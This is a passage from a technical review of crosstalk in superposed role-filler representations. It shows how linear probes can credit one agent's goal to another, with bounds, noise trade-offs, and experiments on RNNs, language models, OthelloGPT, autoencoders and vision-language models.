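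Even the highest-scoring answer is wrong if enough leaks add up. If Alice wants to delete the records but three other agents want to keep them, and each of their roles has a cosine of 0.4 with Alice's, "keep" scores 1.2 on average against 1 for "delete", whatever the width of the vectors. Lecture slides from SZTAKI, a computer science institute in Budapest, give a bound from Smolensky's 1990 paper for this kind of buildup. The intrusion from other roles can equal the correct pattern once the number of bindings reaches the order of √N, where N is the dimension of the role vectors. Random roles have cosines of around 1/√N, so it takes about √N of them to add up to 1 if their contributions all point the same way, and about N if the directions are random.

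The required width therefore depends on whether a probe must be accurate for every combination of pairs or only for typical ones. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider m possible features, of which at most k are active in any text. Here a feature would be a bound pair, such as Alice with "delete". They prove that a width of order k² log m lets linear probes read every feature correctly in every combination, and that the width can't be much smaller. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that with random directions, a width of order k log m is enough to read any one combination fixed in advance correctly with high probability. For 8 active pairs out of 64, scores within 0.5 of their true values and a 1 percent chance of failure, the constants in the two proofs give about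 6,600 dimensions for all combinations and about 600 for a single one.

### Cancelling the rival role

All the readers so far use Alice's role itself as their direction. A trained probe can use any direction, including one perpendicular to Bob's role. If *alice* in the two-component example is still (1, 0) but *bob* is now (0.6, 0.8), then ρ = 0.6. With *delete* = (1, 1) and *keep* = (1, −1), the outer-product table for the original sentence has rows (1.6, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.8). Multiplying it by *alice* gives (1.6, 0.4), which is *delete* + 0.6 *keep*. Multiplying it by (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to *bob*, gives (1, 1), or *delete* alone.

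For any two roles of length 1, the direction that achieves this is

*u* = (*alice* − ρ *bob*) / (1 − ρ²).

Its inner product with *alice* is 1 and with *bob* 0, so the leak disappears however strongly the vector stores Bob's pair. The cost comes from the length of *u*, which is 1/√(1 − ρ²). If the vector also contains noise of equal strength in all directions, such as chance crosstalk from other pairs or unrelated content, the score's noise grows by the same factor. With more agents whose roles are all equally similar, the cost rises further:

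| Role similarity (ρ) | Noise factor, two agents | Noise factor, eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 9.4 |

Because noise falls with the square root of the width, offsetting a 2.3-fold increase in noise takes about 5.3 times as many dimensions, and offsetting a 7.1-fold increase takes about 50 times as many. At ρ = 0.6, cancelling the leak adds little noise compared with the leak of 0.6 that it removes. At ρ = 0.99, the probe can use only the small part of the two roles that differs.

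Radio engineers face the same problem when two users transmit at once with overlapping signals. Lecture notes from Rutgers (2005) derive the same increase in noise: a receiver that completely removes the other user's signal raises the noise variance from σ² to σ²/(1 − ρ²), however strong that signal is. According to the notes, the plain receiver is therefore better when the interfering signal is weak enough. The two approaches give a readout the same mean squared error when the rival's strength equals σ/√(1 − ρ²).

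A probe that minimizes squared error therefore settles on a compromise. If Alice's and Bob's goals vary independently and the vector stores both pairs at strength 1, the best linear probe still responds to Bob's goal by

ρσ² / (σ² + 1 − ρ²)

for each unit of response to Alice's. At ρ = 0.6 this leak is 0.37 when the noise is as strong as the signal, 0.17 when it is half as strong, and about 0.01 when it is a tenth as strong. Some bias toward the rival can thus survive in a probe that is as accurate as a linear probe can be.

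Penalizing large weights, a common way to keep a probe from fitting chance patterns in its training data, has the same effect as noise. Zhang and McCoy used a penalty of 0.1 when computing their unbinding vectors because their fitted role vectors were noisy. For two unit-length roles at ρ = 0.6, that setting would leave a leak of about 0.08.

Exact cancellation depends on the probe directions as well as the stored ones. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose stored directions overlap. Each probe reads its own feature perfectly because it is perpendicular to the other feature's stored direction. They also construct large sets of features that linear probes can read even though the stored directions are nearly parallel. Each stored direction is the sum of a distinctive part and a large shared part, and the probes are nearly perpendicular to the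 shared part. The construction needs long vectors, because different features have to be nearly perpendicular if both the stored directions and the probes must have length close to 1.

The weights of a trained probe are therefore poor evidence of how similar two roles are. A small cosine between the probes for Alice and Bob does not imply that the network stores the two agents in perpendicular directions.

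### What the training texts must vary

A probe learns to cancel Bob's role only if its training texts penalize the leak. Suppose that each agent wants either to delete or to keep, coded as +1 and −1, and that a least-squares probe has a slight preference for small weights. What the probe learns then depends on how the two goals vary together in training:

| Training texts | Direction learned | Response to Bob's goal, relative to Alice's, at ρ = 0.6 |
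|---|---|---|
| Only Alice appears | *alice* | 0.6 |
| Both agents always have the same goal | *alice* + *bob* | 1 |
| The agents always have opposite goals | *alice* − *bob* | −1 |
| The goals vary independently | *alice* − ρ *bob* | 0 |

All four probes can be nearly perfect on new texts of the kind they were trained on. The first probe's training texts don't include Bob, so nothing in them trains it to cancel his contribution. It will work well on single-agent texts but pick up crosstalk as soon as a similar agent appears.

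The training set in the third row consists entirely of swapped pairs, which stop a probe from merely detecting that somebody wants to delete something. But when there are only two goals and the agents always differ, Bob's goal predicts Alice's exactly, so the probe uses both. If both agents then want to delete, their contributions cancel and the probe's output favors neither goal. Adding texts in which the agents agree removes this shortcut. Assigning goals at random from a large set has much the same effect, because Bob's goal is then a poor predictor of Alice's.

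The same thing happens when many goals are paired in fixed ways. If Bob wants to keep the records in every text where Alice wants to delete them, and wants to move them in every text where she wants to copy them, "Bob wants to keep" is as good a sign of Alice's goal as her own binding. The definition of recovery that Garg and colleagues use allows a probe to rely on such pairings. A probe recovers a feature over a particular set of inputs if its output is close to the true value for every input in the set, however large its errors are on other inputs.

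Training can also reduce the chance crosstalk between unrelated roles, but only for small problems. Frady and colleagues replaced the plain readout of their recurrent networks with one fitted by linear regression. Accuracy improved substantially as long as the number of positions times the number of possible symbols was no more than about the number of neurons. Beyond that, the fitted readout was no better than the plain one. By the same rule, eight agents with eight possible goals would need about 64 dimensions, and eight agents with 1,000 possible goals would need about 8,000. Cancelling the bias from one similar role is much easier because it only takes a direction that separates the two roles.

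### Effective dimension

Exact cancellation requires linearly independent roles, and an m-dimensional space can contain at most m of them. If eight roles lie in a four-dimensional subspace, at least four are weighted sums of the others. A direction perpendicular to every role except Alice's is then usually perpendicular to hers too, so a probe that cancels the other roles also cancels the signal for her goal.

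When each probe is scaled to respond to its own role with strength 1, its leak is the sum of its squared responses to all the other roles. With K roles in m dimensions, the average leak per probe is at least K/m − 1.

To derive the bound, we choose the probe for each role that minimizes the total squared leak, then put the responses of all K probes to all K roles in a table. With a suitable scaling, the table is a projection onto m dimensions. Its diagonal entries therefore add up to m, and the squares in each row add up to that row's diagonal entry, p. If we rescale a row so that its diagonal entry is 1, the squared leaks in that row add up to 1/p − 1. Since p averages m/K, the average of 1/p is at least K/m.

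For eight roles, the bound is 0 in eight dimensions, 0.33 in six and 1 in four. In four dimensions, the leaks from the other seven agents are together as strong as the signal. More data or training cannot reduce them, and neither can unused dimensions elsewhere in the network. The decline is gradual, though. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* likewise describes tensor product codes as saturating gracefully when structures grow.

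The random-code formula needs a similar correction. Its sensitivity, √(d/K), is based on the typical cosine between two unrelated unit vectors in d dimensions, which is 1/√d. If every binding lies in a 64-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional stream, their typical cosine is 1/√64. The other 4,032 dimensions contain neither the signal nor the crosstalk, so d in the formula has to be 64. This is the effective dimension, the number of independent directions that carry the bindings. With 16 pairs and eight candidate goals, a random code would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time at the full width and 71 percent of the time at an effective dimension of 64.

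A network seldom uses some directions equally and the rest not at all, so counting directions is not quite enough. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the bound pairs along their principal directions. For random codes with these variances, the squared cosine between two unrelated pairs averages about Σλ²/(Σλ)². The quantity that replaces d for a plain reader is therefore

d_eff = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

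which statisticians call the participation ratio. If ten of 4,096 directions have variance 100 and the rest have variance 1, all 4,096 are in use, but d_eff is only about 249.

A trained probe can do better than this number suggests by giving weak directions more weight. Frady and colleagues point out that their regression readout does this by expanding directions that the inputs drive only weakly. This also expands any noise in those directions. How well a trained probe does therefore depends roughly on the number of directions in which the bindings are stronger than the noise.

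One could estimate all this from a model's activations in three steps. The first is to take many texts with two agents, change only Alice's goal in each, and record how the activation vector changes. Under an outer-product code, the change is (*new goal* − *old goal*) ⊗ *alice*, because everything else in the text cancels. The second is to do the same for Bob and further agents, and compute the participation ratio of all the changes together. The third is to measure how much the vector moves when an irrelevant word changes, and subtract that variance as noise. The cosine between the changes for Alice and Bob, when both replace the same old goal with the same new one, also gives an estimate of ρ.

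Swapping the two goals would be less informative here, because a swap changes the vector by (*keep* − *delete*) ⊗ (*alice* − *bob*). The leak comes from what the two roles have in common, and that cancels out in this difference.

The sample has to be large. If there are really D equally strong directions, n independent changes give a participation ratio of about nD/(n + D). With 100 changes, 1,000 dimensions would look like about 91, and a researcher might then blame crosstalk for errors it could not cause.

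The settings of a fitted model don't determine the dimension either. Zhang and McCoy fitted tensor product codes with 20-dimensional roles and 20-dimensional fillers to a network with 400 hidden units. Their projection from code to network could have used all 400 dimensions, but many of its singular values, which measure how strongly it uses each direction, were close to zero.

### Similar goals and unequal strengths

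Similarity between goals compounds similarity between roles. If "delete" and "keep" have cosine c, reading the outer-product code with Alice's bare role gives

- 1 + ρc for "delete", and
- ρ + c for "keep".

The two scores differ by (1 − ρ)(1 − c). With ρ = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the scores are 1.3 and 1.1, so Alice's goal leads by only 0.2. A trained probe can cancel both kinds of overlap, but each correction increases the noise, and the two factors multiply, here to 1.25 × 1.15 = 1.44.

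This overlap can be useful on ordinary text. Vompa notes that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", may have similar directions, so that each makes the other easier to read. The overlap doesn't help with an unusual combination like "Christmas in July". By the same reasoning, if agents in the training data usually share goals, a leak from Bob to Alice raises a probe's average accuracy but causes errors in texts where their goals differ, which are often the texts that matter most to a safety monitor.

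Even the reader that picks the highest score can be wrong when the pairs are stored at unequal strengths. If the vector stores Bob's pair w times as strongly as Alice's, his goal scores ρw in her readout, so it outscores hers on average once w exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.6, w = 1.7 is enough. Radio engineers call this the near-far problem, because a nearby transmitter drowns out a distant one. In a plot from another set of Rutgers notes, the error rate at ρ = 0.2 rises rapidly with the interfering user's strength. When that user is five times (1/ρ) as strong as the wanted one, the interference exactly cancels the wanted signal half the time and doubles it the other half.

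Stored items have unequal strengths when memory fades. In one version of the networks that Frady and colleagues studied, every stored item shrinks by a constant factor at each step. With a factor of 0.9, a goal stored ten steps ago has 35 percent of its original strength. A rival goal stored just now would win in the plain readout whenever ρ is above 0.35. Transformers have no such fixed decay, but their attention weights differ from token to token, so there is no reason to expect equal strengths.

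Normalization does not fix the imbalance. Transformers usually rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it, but Vompa points out that this scales signal and interference by the same factor. Rescaling does affect a probe with a fixed threshold. The sum of K unrelated pairs of equal strength is about √K times as long as one pair, so after rescaling, each pair's score falls to 1/√K of what it would be alone. With four agents, a probe calibrated on texts with one agent gives Alice's goal half its usual score. The probe may then miss her goal, which is an error but not a false attribution.

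### Nonlinear clean-up

The limits so far apply to linear probes. The simplest nonlinear step is to subtract a constant from each score and set negative results to zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a nonlinear decoder can suppress small, rare interference but also shrinks the real values. Subtracting 0.1 removes a leak of 0.1 and reduces a signal of 1 to 0.9, while removing a leak of 0.6 reduces the same signal to 0.4. Garg and colleagues prove that a layer needs almost as much width for these probes as for linear ones.

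Far more effective methods decode the other pairs first and subtract them. In *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023) compared ten ways of decoding sequences of symbols from 500-dimensional random codes. In one, called explaining away, the decoder guesses every symbol with the plain readout, subtracts its guesses for all positions but one, and reads that position again. With Alice and Bob, it would first decode Bob's goal as "keep" and subtract *keep* ⊗ *bob*. Alice's readout would then have no leak and no amplified noise.

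The method depends on good first guesses. If the decoder wrongly decodes Bob's goal as "copy", Alice's readout becomes *delete* + ρ *keep* − ρ *copy*, which adds interference instead of removing it. In the experiments, explaining away kept accuracy near perfect at loads where the plain readout had begun to fail. Beyond a critical load, its accuracy dropped sharply because wrong guesses added noise. Subtracting one symbol at a time, starting with the most confident guess, raised the critical load and made the decline more gradual.

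The best results came from combining such subtraction with LASSO, a regression method that favors solutions with mostly zero coefficients. For an alphabet of 100 symbols, the combination recovered 1.26 bits per dimension, up from an earlier record of 0.60. It also took several orders of magnitude more computation than the simplest readouts. Explaining away did worse than the plain readout when the experimenters clipped large components of the stored vector, because it assumes that the vector is an exact sum.

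These results matter for probes because a model may be able to decode features that a linear probe cannot. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) separates features that a linear decoder can recover from those that need a nonlinear one. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoding of this kind, and argues that they could therefore pack features too densely for linear probes to decode. The proof is not evidence that trained language models do this. If they do, a linear probe could confuse Alice's goal with Bob's even though the model distinguishes them.

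### Attention as binding

All of this assumes that a language model stores bindings in something like a vector symbolic architecture. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) argues that transformers do so approximately. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key and a value vector for each token it can attend to. It compares the query with every key, turns the similarities into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In Dhayalkar's reading, keys are roles, values are fillers, and the weighting is a soft form of unbinding. The residual stream then sums the outputs of many heads and layers, as superposition does.

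According to Dhayalkar, the analogy works best when the keys are nearly perpendicular, each head concentrates on a few tokens, and normalization keeps the geometry consistent. Real models only partly meet these conditions. Learned keys overlap, heads often serve several functions, attention may spread over many tokens, and successive layers mix roles with fillers. Dhayalkar connects these departures to errors in which a model swaps or duplicates variables. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

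Two further differences affect how far the crosstalk theory carries over. The first is that attention weights are exponential in the similarity between query and key, while the leak in a linear readout is proportional to it. Suppose a head looks for Alice among two tokens, one for her and one for Bob, and a perfectly matching key has an attention score of 10 before the exponential. With equally long keys of cosine ρ, Bob's token receives a weight of

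1 / (1 + e^(10(1 − ρ))).

The remaining leak is 1.8 percent at ρ = 0.6, 27 percent at 0.9 and 48 percent at 0.99. Sharp attention removes most of the leak between moderately similar roles, and a probe on the same model may have crosstalk that the head avoids. The head also reads each token's key and value separately rather than recovering them from a sum, so the number of pairs in the text is not the load K unless the model has copied those pairs into one vector.

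The second difference is that the head outputs a weighted average of values, which contains no keys. If a head gives equal weight to Alice's token and Bob's, and the values contain only the goals, it writes *delete* + *keep* into the stream, a sum without bindings. Keys determine which fillers the head copies, but they do not mark the copies with a role.

For one residual stream to preserve which agent has which goal, something else has to mark the pairing. The value may already contain the agent as well as the goal, or one head may consistently fetch the first agent's goal and another head the second's. Each head multiplies what it copies by its own matrices, so using separate heads would be the matrix binding that Wattenberg and Viégas describe. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) also interprets binding in GPT-2, an early OpenAI transformer, as multiplying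 a concept vector by a suitable matrix.

With matrix binding, the similarity between *M*₁ *keep* and *M*₂ *keep*, the two versions of the same goal, determines the leak. This similarity can differ from goal to goal, so a single ρ for two agents may be too simple. Dhayalkar proposes a test that would measure such effects directly by storing several bindings at once, varying their number and similarity, and plotting how well a probe recovers each filler.

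## Trained networks whose role-filler structure can be checked

The crosstalk theory applies to a probe only if the network stores role-filler pairs as a sum of bound vectors. Researchers can check this in networks whose inputs have a known structure by fitting a role-filler code to the activations and measuring how closely the code reproduces them. Such codes fit small networks closely and language models fairly well, at least on simple sentences. But a good fit is compatible with almost any amount of crosstalk, and the experiments that measured fit did not count false attributions.

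### Fitting an outer-product code to hidden states

Zhang and McCoy fitted their codes with a tensor product encoder, a small model with one learned vector for each filler and one for each role. For a given input, the encoder forms the outer-product code and applies a linear map W and a constant offset b:

W(Σ *filler* ⊗ *role*) + b.

The encoder outputs a vector of the same length as the network's activations. The researchers specify which fillers and roles each input contains. They keep the network frozen and train the encoder's vectors, along with W and b, to minimize the squared difference between the encoder's output and the network's activation.

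They used two measures of fit. R² is the share of the variance in the activations that the encoder reproduces. Substitution accuracy is how often the rest of the network still gives the right output when the encoder's vector replaces the real one.

The simplest networks Zhang and McCoy studied read six numbers between 0 and 19 and then copied or reversed the sequence. The positions are the roles and the numbers are the fillers. For each task, they trained a plain recurrent network and two variants, the GRU and the LSTM, which have gates that control what they remember. None of the six networks made errors on new sequences. The fitted encoders had an average substitution accuracy of 99.97 percent and an average R² of 0.94.

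They then studied sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted the last-layer activation at the full stop for language models, and the single vector that represents the whole text for embedding models.

| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding | 0.90 |
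| GPT-OSS-20B | language | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | language | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | language | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because their training does not directly optimize the vector at the full stop to represent the sentence.

The fitted structure also affects what the models do. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation from one text with the corresponding activation from another and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. Zhang and McCoy gave the three language models a sentence about an actor seeing a student, followed by "the student will be seen by the", and patched in activations from the same text with a linguist in place of the actor. They then repeated the experiment with patches calculated only from the encoder's predicted difference between the two subjects. In every model, the effects of the calculated and real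 patches had a correlation above 0.999 across layers and token positions.

That experiment changes which concepts the text contains, whereas *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) reports changing only a binding. They fitted the same kind of code to seven language models and used it to edit activations. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. This is good evidence that the model's later computation uses the binding the code describes.

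### What a good fit leaves open

The encoder is very flexible. Applying W to an outer product has the same effect as multiplying the filler by a matrix that depends on the role, so the fitted code for a sentence can also be written as

*M*₁ *actor* + *M*₂ *see* + *M*₃ *chef* + b.

This is the matrix binding that Wattenberg and Viégas describe. A good fit therefore does not show whether a network binds by outer product or by matrix.

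R² on familiar word-role pairs tests only whether a sentence's vector is the sum of contributions from its three words. A high R² doesn't require the same word to have related vectors in different roles. The sentences contain 82 different words, and the encoder's filler vectors had at least 128 components, enough for all 82 to be linearly independent. Suitable matrices can then map each word's filler vector to any vector in each role, so the encoder could fit a network just as well if it used unrelated vectors for "actor as subject" and "actor as object".

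Pairs the encoder has not seen are a harder test. Zhang and McCoy withheld seven occupations from the subject role and seven others from the object role. On sentences with at least one withheld pair, R² for the embedding models averaged 0.95, compared with 0.97 on familiar pairs. Part of that score comes from the familiar words in the same sentence, but it should have dropped much more if the vectors for the withheld pairs were unrelated. For withheld number-position pairs, substitution accuracy averaged 94 percent, ranging from 82 percent for the GRU that copied sequences to 100 percent for both plain recurrent networks. McCoy and colleagues likewise report that a code fitted without "scientist" as a subject generalized to sentences where "scientist" is a subject. They think language models are unlikely to learn a separate vector for every combination of word and position.

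The code leaves 26 to 36 percent of the variance in the language models' activations unexplained. This remainder is the same each time a model reads a given sentence, so it isn't random noise. Every sentence follows the same template, so the activation at the full stop depends only on the three words. The encoder can match any sum of separate contributions from those words, so the remainder must come from particular combinations of them, such as a component that appears only when a doctor visits a nurse, or from imperfect fitting.

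The share of variance that the encoder leaves unexplained does not measure crosstalk. Suppose a network stores two goals in a perfect outer-product code, and their role vectors have a similarity of 0.6. The encoder will fit this code with an R² of 1, but a readout that uses one role vector directly will still pick up 0.6 of the other goal. And a large unexplained component does not affect a linear probe if it is perpendicular to the probe's weights.

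### Probes built from the fitted code

On the sentences, the probes that Zhang and McCoy built from their fitted encoders by unbinding were 89.6 to 100 percent accurate, and ordinary trained probes were 96.5 to 100 percent accurate. The gap was largest for subjects in ModernBERT, where the built probes were 89.6 percent accurate and the trained probes 99.3 percent.

The number sequences are more revealing, because there some trained probes did badly on networks that performed perfectly. These are the results for the networks that reversed their input, with probes for the first number in the sequence:

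| Network | R² | Substitution accuracy | Trained probe | Constructed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 0.83 | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| GRU | 0.93 | 99.96% | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| LSTM | 0.97 | 99.98% | 65.9% | 75.6% |

The network with the most unexplained variance has the most accurate probes, so R² does not reliably predict probe errors. The GRU's activation must contain the first number, because the network later outputs it correctly, but a linear probe gets it wrong about 40% of the time.

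The GRU's state has 256 components, enough for all 120 possible pairs of six positions and 20 numbers to have linearly independent vectors, so a shortage of dimensions is not an obvious explanation for the probe's errors. The probe was more accurate for numbers the network outputs sooner. When the GRU reversed sequences, accuracy rose steadily from 58.7 percent for the first number to 100 percent for the last, which the network outputs first. When it copied them, accuracy was 100 percent for the first two numbers and about 95 percent for the last two. The network may store the numbers it outputs later more weakly, which would expose them to crosstalk from the others, or in a form that becomes linear only as it produces its output. Some of the errors could also come from training, since the probes were trained for only five passes through the data and the LSTM's trained probe did worse than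 the constructed one.

Examining the probes' wrong answers would help decide between these explanations, but Zhang and McCoy report how often each probe was right without breaking down its errors. In random sequences of this kind, a wrong number chosen by chance would match the number at one of the other five positions about 23 percent of the time. Crosstalk between similar positions would raise that share.

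The experiments also did not vary the load or the role similarity. Every sequence had six numbers, and every sentence had three content words. The encoder's role vectors had more dimensions than there were roles, which almost guarantees that exact unbinding vectors exist, and the work did not cover approximate unbinding. The experiments therefore support the theory's assumption about the form of the code, but in a setting chosen to avoid the conditions that make crosstalk unavoidable.

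### Squares and colours in Othello

Othello offers a much higher load. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves from 20 million game transcripts, without ever being shown the board. Earlier researchers found that linear probes can read the state of each of the 64 squares from its activations if the labels are "empty", "current player" and "opponent" instead of black and white. This takes 192 probe directions, one for each combination of square and state.

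In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether those directions share parts. Their probe has a vector for each square, a vector for each state (which they call a colour), and a linear map from the activation to a binding matrix. The score for a colour on a square is the binding matrix multiplied by the square's vector on one side and the colour's vector on the other.

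The probe used 52 dimensions for squares and two for colours. It matched the linear probes' 99 percent accuracy with 57.5 percent as many parameters. One colour dimension separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the two players. An ordinary low-rank compression of the linear probes to the same number of parameters was only 85 percent accurate, so the reduction comes from the division into squares and colours and not merely from redundancy.

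Passing each pair of square and colour vectors back through the map also gives a direction in the model's activation space. Lee and colleagues compared these directions with the linear probes, which they had trained independently. With 64 square dimensions, the match was almost perfect, as expected, because the probe then has enough room to store each linear probe separately. The match was still close with 56 dimensions, which are too few to do this.

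Compressing 64 squares into 52 dimensions makes some crosstalk inevitable. By the bound derived earlier for K roles in m dimensions, the average squared leak into each square's readout is at least 64/52 − 1, or 0.23, of the squared signal. If every square were equally likely to be in each state, independently of the others, a leak of this size would cause errors in about 1 percent of readings. A probe can therefore be 99 percent accurate despite crosstalk created by its own compression.

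These results do not show that OthelloGPT binds by outer product. Lee and colleagues expressly decline to claim that it does, and one of their controls shows why. They gave each of the 192 square-colour combinations an unrelated random vector, represented a board as the sum of 64 of them, and trained the same kind of probe on the sums. This probe was also 99 percent accurate, although the vectors had no shared structure. By the accuracy formula, a plain readout of this code would be right about 96 percent of the time, so training the probe, perhaps helped by regularities in the boards, removed most of the crosstalk errors.

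In the probe trained on OthelloGPT, neighbouring squares tend to have similar vectors. About 60 percent of a square's nearest neighbours in vector space are also its neighbours on the board, and the distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54 percent of the variance in the cosine between their vectors. In the control, distance still explains 24 percent, although the random vectors' stored directions are unrelated by construction. Some of the similarity therefore comes from the probe and the statistics of the game. If the model's stored roles were as similar as the probe's vectors, a plain reader should confuse adjacent squares more often than distant ones.

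Lee and colleagues varied the number of dimensions in the probe, but the board always had 64 squares. They report average accuracy without checking whether the errors came from other squares. A useful count would compare how often errors match the states of adjacent and distant squares, after correcting for the fact that neighbouring pieces often have the same colour. Counting errors that match any other square would not help, because most boards contain all three states, so nearly every wrong answer matches some other square.

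They did confirm that the directions affect the model's moves. After they edited the model's representation of one square, OthelloGPT predicted the legal moves for the altered board with almost no errors. Editing several squares at once also worked. They chose the strength of each edit separately for every test position, so these results describe the best case.

### Translating activations into a ±1 code

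Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, took a different approach. Instead of fitting a code to a network's activations, they trained a separate network to translate the activations into a Multiply-Add-Permute code of their own. The text "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso", for instance, has the target

*denmark* ⊙ *krone* + *mexico* ⊙ *peso*,

with each component rounded to +1 or −1. Multiplying the translated vector by *mexico* should then give a noisy version of *peso*.

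The method translates a language model's activations at the last token before the answer into a 4,096-component vector. It takes the activations from the upper half of the model's layers, sorts them into five clusters, adds up the cluster averages and passes the sum through a three-layer network with 55 to 71 million parameters. Bronzini and colleagues trained one network for each of six language models, from GPT-2 to the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout, with 2,996 concepts in the code. On held-out texts, the output matched 92 to 94 percent of the target's components.

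For the main test, they changed the wording to "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to" and read a different token. The missing word was the top answer in 83 percent of cases on average, ranging from 69 percent for GPT-2 to 89 percent for Llama 3.1. The models themselves ranked it as the most likely next token only 35 percent of the time. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 87 and 8 percent, and the second was low mostly because the model usually predicted a space first.

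In most failures, the probe found no concept above its threshold. These blanks occurred in 12 percent of texts on average. For Llama 4 Scout and OLMo-2, they averaged about 90 percent on arithmetic analogies, 35 percent on category analogies such as "limousine is to car", and 1 percent on word endings.

The probe would make a false attribution if it reported the krone as Mexico's currency. The published breakdown has no category for this error, but the outcomes it lists account for 98.7 percent of texts on average, so the error must be rare. Crosstalk within the code is very unlikely to cause it, because with only two pairs in 4,096 dimensions, the threshold of 0.1 for detecting a concept is more than six standard deviations above the typical similarity of unrelated vectors. If the error did occur, the cause would be the translation or the language model.

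A more serious problem is that the test used the same analogies as the training set in new wording. A translating network of this size could learn that Mexico goes with the peso and supply the answer itself. Bronzini and colleagues see signs of this in about 2 percent of texts, where the probe linked a word to a partner from another type of analogy. Australia, for example, appears in the data with both Canberra and English. Accuracy fell to 8 percent in a control with shuffled activations and to 10 percent in one with concepts unrelated to the text. These results rule out guessing, but a network that had memorized the pairs would also fail on shuffled activations.

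The load stayed at two pairs throughout the analogy task. Another experiment, with questions about Wikipedia passages, varied the number of concepts. Its code was a plain sum without bindings, so it could not represent who has what. Cosine similarity to the target fell from 0.89 to 0.44 for Llama 3.1, but this drop does not measure the effect of load because the texts and the targets had both changed.

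The probe's nonlinear translation outputs a ±1 code, but the language model may store the same information in another form. The translation's success therefore does not show that the model binds by multiplying components.

### Varying the load in a trained memory

The Superposed Latent Autoencoder is a trained network whose designers did vary the load. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. To give each image a longer code without using more storage, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Superposed Latent Autoencoder*, made the codes K times as long and added K of them into one memory. Each place in the memory has a fixed random key that shuffles a code's components and flips some of their signs. Reversing one key restores that image's code exactly, but with the other codes still added to it in scrambled form.

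Scrambling preserves a vector's length, so the total energy of the interference (its squared length) is on average the sum of the energies of the other codes. With eight equally strong images, that is seven times the energy of the wanted one. But the random keys spread this energy over all directions. Zhao and colleagues prove that the interference in the output of a linear probe with fixed weights of length 1 averages zero, and that its variance is the total energy divided by the number of dimensions. The calculation is the same as for random ±1 codes, although this network learned the contents of its codes.

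They trained the system on five image collections and compared 45 configurations at loads of two, four and eight. The figures below are medians, expressed as percentages of the error of an ordinary autoencoder with the same storage per image:

| Images per memory (K) | Error removed by longer codes | Error added by sharing | Net reduction in error | Configurations that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
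| 2 | 48.2% | 38.5% | 7.7% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 79.3% | 69.5% | −3.9% | 35.6% |
| 8 | 88.8% | 91.8% | −12.3% | 24.4% |

From two images to eight, the error added by sharing rose in every configuration.

A probe's false attributions need not rise at the same rate. Reconstructing an image requires every component of its code, and the interference in each component grows with K − 1 regardless of the code's length. But a probe that chooses among a few answers combines evidence from many components, and in this design the codes lengthen in proportion to K, which keeps the ratio of width to load constant. By the accuracy formula, the probe should therefore choose correctly about as often with eight images as with two, even though the reconstructed images get worse.

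Zhao and colleagues measured reconstruction error, not whether features of one image turned up in another. Their most drastic ablation, removing the keys from a two-image memory, probably did mix features this way. It raised the reconstruction error by 759.5 percent, whereas removing the learned network that cleans up interference raised it by only 2.6 percent. Without keys, the memory is a plain sum, so a request for either image retrieves the same vector. Since the images are paired at random, the reconstruction with the lowest expected squared error is a blend of the two, which gives each image some of the other's features.

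## Image scenes in which features are credited to the wrong object

Experiments with pictures of coloured shapes come closer to counting false attributions than those that measure how well a role-filler code fits a network.

Someone who glimpses a red square and a blue circle may report a blue square, an error that psychologists call an illusory conjunction. In Anne Treisman's explanation, summarized in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026), attention normally selects one location at a time and joins the features there. Without that step, a feature of one object can end up attached to another. Vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text, process all parts of the image in parallel, so they may be prone to the same error.

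If shapes are roles and colours are fillers, the blue in "blue square" is a rival filler. Coloured shapes let an experimenter vary load and feature sharing separately. Four objects in four colours and four shapes share no features, while four objects that combine two colours with two shapes share many, although the load is the same.

### Load and feature sharing

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. In one task, the models had to say whether an image contained a target among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target was a green circle among red circles, all four models were always right. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90 percent with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. Adding objects therefore reduced accuracy only when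 some of them shared the target's color and others shared its shape.

Campbell and colleagues measured the opportunity for such errors by counting feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes them up might report a yellow X. The four objects with two colours and two shapes contain four triplets, and the four with nothing in common contain none. The count measures feature sharing and doesn't cover every possible error, since a red square and a blue circle contain no triplet but a model could still report a red circle.

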